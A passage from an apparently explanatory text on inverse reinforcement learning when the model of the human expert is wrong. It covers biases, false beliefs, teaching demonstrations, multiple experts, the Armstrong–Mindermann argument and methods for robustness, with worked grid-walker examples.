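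A softmax learner with β = 1 predicts that a student who wants the essay done will wait on 48% of days, and that a student who doesn't care about it will wait on 95%. Each day of waiting doubles the odds that the student doesn't care, to about 1,000 to 1 after ten days. A learner that accounted for the bias would predict that the student who wants the essay done will wait on 81% of days. Ten days of waiting would then favour the wrong explanation by only 5 to 1.

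False beliefs about the environment can be just as misleading. Suppose the walker has H1's preferences but confuses two cells, expecting "both" when it enters "blue only" and "blue only" when it enters "both". The table shows how often this walker would choose each cell at β = 1, and what the learner would expect from a walker who knows the cells.

| Cell | Confused walker with H1 | Expected under H1 | Expected under H2 |
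|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 20.6% | 20.6% | 19.7% |
| red only | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| blue only | 56.0% | 20.6% | 53.4% |
| both | 20.6% | 56.0% | 19.7% |

The confused walker behaves almost exactly as H2 predicts. After ten choices, the learner would typically favour H2 over H1 by almost 30 to 1.

People also plan less thoroughly than Q* requires. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* simulates a taxi driver who relies on familiar routes. To reach a landmark, the driver may go to a well-known place nearby and continue from there, even when a more direct route exists. The learner must infer which cells of a 5 × 5 grid the driver can cross without penalty. After five trips, standard Bayesian IRL gave the true reward a probability below 0.03, and more trips lowered it further. A learner that allowed for familiar routes, without being told which ones this driver used,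 gave the true reward a probability of 0.55.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

A person who is teaching chooses actions both to earn reward and to show an observer what the reward is. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) models a teacher who picks a demonstration j with probability proportional to P(R|j)^α. Here P(R|j) is the probability that an observer who believed the teacher was simply doing the task would give to the true reward R after seeing j. The larger α is, the more the teacher favours the clearest demonstrations.

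Experiments with people recruited online tested whether people act differently when teaching a task than when only doing it. In one task, people had to reach one of three possible goals. Those who were teaching took a path that separated their goal from the others on 1.8 of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for those only doing the task. In another, crossing a coloured tile either had no effect on the score or lost points, depending on the colour. People who were teaching detoured to step on the safe colours and looped back over them, returning to a cell 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

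An efficient planner would not make these detours, yet a standard maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm learned the true rewards better from the teachers. The loops carried no penalty on safe tiles, so they barely contradicted the assumption of near-optimality, and they showed which tiles were safe. However, Ho and colleagues had restricted the algorithm to rewards that were never positive for coloured tiles. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from repeated visits to an orange tile that the person liked orange.

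### Several people taken for one

Suppose half of the demonstrations come from a walker with H1's rewards and half from a walker with H2's. With β = 1 and unlimited data, the best-fitting single reward gives "both" 0.63, "blue only" 0.61 and "red only" −1.39, relative to "neither". "Both" and "blue only" are almost equal under this reward, although the H1 walker prefers "both" by a full unit and the H2 walker prefers "blue only" by the same amount. An apprentice with this reward would choose "both" for everyone, which is right for the H1 walker but gives the H2 walker one unit less reward than "blue only" would.

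More data would only make the learner more confident in this compromise. Inferring a separate reward function for each walker would avoid the problem, but that requires knowing who produced which demonstrations, and there might be too few from each walker.

### Which errors in the expert model are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for when an error in the expert model does no harm, assuming unlimited data. Let f be the assumed model, which turns a reward function into a policy, and let g be the way the expert really chooses. If the true reward is R, the learner looks for a reward R̂ with f(R̂) = g(R). The test requires a decision about which rewards count as equivalent. Provided that f would identify the reward up to equivalence if it were correct, the error is harmless exactly when

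g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t always turns a reward into an equivalent one. In other words, the expert has to behave as the assumed model would under an equivalent reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, a positive multiple, or a change to the rewards of an action's possible outcomes that leaves their average the same. Of these, only the multiple affects softmax choices, and it has the same effect as changing β. If rewards that rank policies identically count as equivalent, the softmax model therefore still recovers an equivalent reward when its β is wrong, as long as the true β is the same in every state, but not when the model is wrong in any other way.

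A weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward and the true reward have the same optimal policies. The softmax model meets it for any expert who takes every action at least occasionally and whose most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The ε-greedy walker with ε = 0.2 is such an expert, since it sometimes enters every cell and enters "both" most often. A softmax learner with β = 1 would infer a reward of 2.83 for "both" and 0 for the rest. It would identify the best cell but miss that "red only" is worse than "neither", which would matter in a place that had only those two. The confused walker fails even the weaker standard, and so does the procrastinating student, whose most frequent action, waiting, is not optimal.

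In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one. They remove the differences that don't affect how rewards rank policies and scale both rewards to the same length. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are opposites. On the walker's four cells, where shaping can only add a constant, the reward inferred from the ε-greedy walker is 0.41 away from H1. H2 is about as far from H1, at 0.42, although it gets the best cell wrong.

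Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the expert model can cause very large errors in the reward. For example, if a person picks one of two options 50.1% of the time, lowering that frequency by 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference, and the distance jumps from 0 to 1. The reversal does almost no harm if the person is nearly indifferent, so the distance overstates the harm in that case, but the harm is real if the person cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

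Hong and colleagues warned in 2022 that small errors in the expert model can have large effects. Skalse and Abate object that this earlier work assumed one reward fits the data best and measured plain differences between rewards, which can be tiny even when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Many of the earlier results also require strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the likelihood has a single, sharply curved peak. Hong and colleagues left open whether typical problems meet this condition.

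Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan argued in 2021 that an irrational expert can also reveal more about the reward than a rational one if the learner models the irrationality correctly. For example, a perfect walker's choices could not separate H1 from a reward of 1 for "both" and 0 for every other cell, but 30 choices by an imperfect walker with β = 1 would typically favour H1 by about 26 to 1.

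### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the learner cannot infer both the expert model and the reward without further assumptions. They define a planner as the function that turns a person's reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases.

1. Behaviour reveals only the result of planning. Even a learner that knows a person's entire policy π knows only that p(R) = π, where p is the person's planner and R is the reward.
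2. Every reward fits. For any R, there is a planner that produces π, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns π. Observation therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever policy the learner then adopts, under some reward it loses at least half as much as the worst possible loss.
3. A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A short program can turn any pair that fits into π, and another can turn π into a degenerate pair. One such pair combines a zero reward with the planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a planner that cares only about the next reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These pairs are about as simple as any that fit.
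4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complicated, because it has to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, seeing an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and it did so more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include facts like these.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the degenerate pairs over the reasonable one. Even if it didn't, it would not reliably distinguish a reward from its opposite. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair with both reversed, and describing the reversal takes only a short program. In the walker's one-step problem, changing the sign of β and of every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A walker with H1's preferences and β = 1 behaves exactly like one who hates "both" and, with β = −1, tends to pick what it likes least.

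Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps. The third holds for programming languages in which the basic operations are short, and what counts as "about as simple" depends on a constant. If a prior halves the probability for every extra bit of description, a reversal that takes ten bits makes the opposite reward about 1,000 times less probable. Further observations could not change that ratio, but the prior alone would be enough to choose between the two rewards in practice. The fourth step, which the argument about reversed rewards does not need, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting, for example, that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

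### Assumptions about people

Standard Bayesian IRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance, for example as a softmax with a positive β. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a choice a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as roughly rational that cannot be inferred from observation. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree. People must therefore share some normative assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann propose looking for a minimal set.

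Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first attempt and identify two assumptions behind it: that the person's planner is close to a noisily rational one, which serves as the starting point for learning, and that the learner can see how the planner behaves when the reward is known. Either assumption would rule out the reversed walker, because a negative β is far from noisy rationality, and a reversed walker told to pursue H1's rewards would mostly head for "red only". But learning from known rewards helps with unknown ones only if the person has the same biases in both cases.

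Another idea is to get a prior over planners by treating biases as a sensible use of limited mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice and object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

Owain Evans and colleagues made more specific assumptions in work from 2015 and 2016. Their learner infers particular biases, including short-sighted planning and inconsistent preferences over time, together with the person's preferences. This could help in the example of the procrastinating student. Suppose the essay has a deadline, and the student waits ten days and writes it on the last possible day. A learner that accounts for the bias would now assign the two explanations about equal probability. A learner that assumes an unbiased student would still favour the wrong one by 68 to 1.

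### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer what the expert believes about the environment as well as what the expert wants. Each hypothesis combines a reward function with a set of transition probabilities P̂ that the expert believes in. The prior over beliefs is proportional to

exp(λ Σ log P̂(s′|s,a)),

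where the sum runs over the observed transitions. A large λ means that the learner expects the expert to understand the environment well, and a λ near zero allows almost any belief.

This prior is necessary because high rewards and optimistic beliefs can explain the same action. An expert may walk towards a cell because it is valuable or because the expert mistakenly believes it leads somewhere valuable. In a 5 × 5 grid where the expert walked to one corner, Wei and colleagues represented the reward as the probability that each cell was the target. With λ = 0.5, the learner gave the correct corner a probability of 0.43. With λ = 0.001, it gave the corner only 0.21 and inferred that the expert believed it could move diagonally towards the goal, which the grid does not allow.

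On simulated robots, the two versions of the method did better than earlier methods in six of nine comparisons. These tests measured the robots' performance, not whether the inferred beliefs were right. Wei and colleagues leave biased demonstrators to future work.

In the confused walker example, H1 with swapped cells and H2 with correct beliefs predict such similar choices that the learner would need to see about 160 of them to favour the true hypothesis by 20 to 1. With fewer choices, the prior determines which hypothesis the learner favours. A large λ stops the learner from attributing false beliefs to an expert who has none, but it also prevents the learner from detecting false beliefs that the expert does hold.

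### Sorting demonstrations by person

When the demonstrations come from an unknown number of people, the learner can infer which reward each person has. Choi and Kim did this in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) with a Dirichlet process mixture, which assigns whole trajectories to groups that each have their own reward function. Michini and How use the same prior, the Chinese restaurant process, to assign single choices to subgoals.

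For example, suppose one trajectory consists of the walker's usual three choices, "both" twice and "neither" once, and another consists of "blue only" twice and "neither" once. If the prior gives one group and two groups equal probability, and all three hypotheses are equally likely for each group, the posterior probability of two groups is 0.66. Longer trajectories would make the number of groups more certain.

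Choi and Kim's sampler alternates between moving trajectories to other groups and adjusting each group's reward in the direction that raises its posterior density. They tested it on a simulated highway with three drivers, one of whom liked to hit other cars. Its expected value difference was 0.35, compared with 0.52 when the learner treated every trajectory separately. An earlier method, which needs a limit on the number of groups, scored 4.53 when the limit was the true number of groups and 0.89 when it was twice that. Choi and Kim attribute the earlier method's poor results to getting stuck in a local optimum.

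Another experiment used twelve trajectories from four players of a Mario game with different styles. The learner sorted the trajectories into five groups. It grouped one of the coin collector's trajectories with those of the all-round expert, and split the trajectories of a player who liked killing enemies between two groups.

In July 2026, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* tested this approach on 10 × 10 objectworlds and scored the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. The score was 1.000 with two kinds of expert, but with three it was 0.58 in one grid and 0.48 in another. According to the abstract, the sampler found the right number of groups in every run, but according to the detailed results, it repeatedly merged two of the three groups in the second grid.

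The scores were low because one kind of expert liked blue but the first grid had no blue objects, so these experts only avoided red and often behaved like the third kind. No prior can separate experts whose goals lead to the same behaviour. The learner scored perfectly for two kinds of expert, but the inferred weights were 1.355 away from the true ones after both were scaled to length 1. Unrelated lists of weights would be about 1.41 apart, so by this measure the learner sorted the experts correctly without recovering what they wanted.

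### Limiting the shortfall instead of modelling it

Another approach is to specify only how suboptimal the expert may be, not what kind of mistakes it makes. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) first infer a distribution over the expert's policies, then weight each reward function by exp(−cΔ), where Δ measures how far a policy falls short under that reward and c sets how strongly the method assumes good behaviour. They average over an unknown β instead of fixing it.

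Villin and Dimitrakakis study agents that care about their own rewards and, to an unknown degree, about the rewards of others. An observer who ignores this can misread behaviour, since a cook who makes way for a colleague may gain nothing personally from it. They prove that watching each agent in two sufficiently different groups can separate altruism from the agent's own reward. In random games, the best version of their method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024, compared with 0.040 for a softmax likelihood and an expected error of 1 for guessing. With data from only one group, the softmax likelihood did much better, with an error of 0.059 compared with 0.352 for their method.

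The simulated agents followed the softmax, so these tests don't show how well the method works for agents that don't. The best version also defines Δ as the distance between a policy and a softmax response, which keeps the softmax as the standard of good behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures capture human irrationality.

Kim and colleagues' May 2026 method rules out rewards under which a demonstrator would be too far from optimal. Someone has to declare how much value each demonstrator may lose. Under H1, the walker's three choices earned an average of 0.67 out of a possible 1, a loss of 0.33. The loss is 1 under H2 and 0 under H3. A limit of 0.4 would rule out H2 and keep H1 and H3. A limit of 0.2 would wrongly rule out H1 as well. No limit could rule out H3, because its loss is 0.

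Kim and colleagues choose the reward from the set under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad. If the bad policy chooses cells at random, the walker outperforms it by 0.92 under H1 and by 0 under H3, so the learner chooses H1. This step is also a normative assumption. It excludes rewards under which the demonstrators do no better than the bad policy.

They prove that the remaining set can come close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. This requires that the declared limits are correct and that the demonstrators' strengths together cover the task. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. The table shows how suboptimal the true best policy looked under the learned reward, so lower is better.

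| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

At each shortcut, 19 of the 20 demonstrators made the same mistake, so fitting the most common behaviour could not work. In a similar test with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model scored a fully correct response above a nearly correct one in 70% of cases on average, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL, which is worse than chance.

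The feasible-set method has an advantage in both tests because what one demonstrator doesn't know, another does. In practice the limits are often unknown, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

### Checking the model against behaviour

Predicting held-out choices can reveal a bad model of the expert as well as a bad inference method. For a walker whose true β is 1, H1 gives held-out choices an average log probability of −1.08 if the learner assumes the right β and −2.49 if it assumes β = 5. Random guessing scores −1.39, so held-out choices would quickly show that a learner that trusted H1 and assumed β = 5 was predicting worse than chance.

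A held-out test is more informative when the person's true goal is known. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used games in which players try to reach a given Wikipedia page by clicking links from one page to another. From the first few clicks, the learner had to tell the target from another page that was equally far away. Standard Bayesian IRL was right 62% of the time on average. Allowing for players' use of familiar routes through popular pages raised this to 66%, which suggests that players plan this way but leaves most of the errors unexplained.

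Posterior predictive tests look for patterns in the demonstrations that the model misses. The practitioner draws rewards from the posterior, simulates an expert with each one, and compares the simulated demonstrations with the real ones. Whether this reveals a problem depends on which statistic the practitioner compares. A single reward fitted to the H1 and H2 walkers together can reproduce exactly how often they choose each cell overall, so comparing overall frequencies would reveal nothing. But the model predicts that each walker chooses "both" 38% of the time, when one does so 56% of the time and the other 20%. With 30 choices from each walker, this 36-point difference is 2.9 standard deviations from the predicted difference of zero.

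In the student example, the model can be tested by comparing simulated and real behavior at deadlines. A simulated student who doesn't care about essays writes one on the last day only 5% of the time, so a real student who regularly writes essays on the last day contradicts the model. Even when such tests find no specific flaw, the standard models are only approximate. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human demonstrations and those simulated from these models.

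None of these checks can distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour. The reversed walker, who hates "both" and chooses badly, passes every test that H1 passes, however much data the learner has. The confused walker would pass most tests for H2 until the learner had seen a few hundred choices.

Changing the situation can separate some of these explanations. If someone corrects the walker's mistake about the cells, the walker will keep choosing "blue only" under H2 but switch to "both" under H1. Giving a person a task with a known reward can also reveal biases. Another option is to ask people what they want, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values change with the order of the questions.
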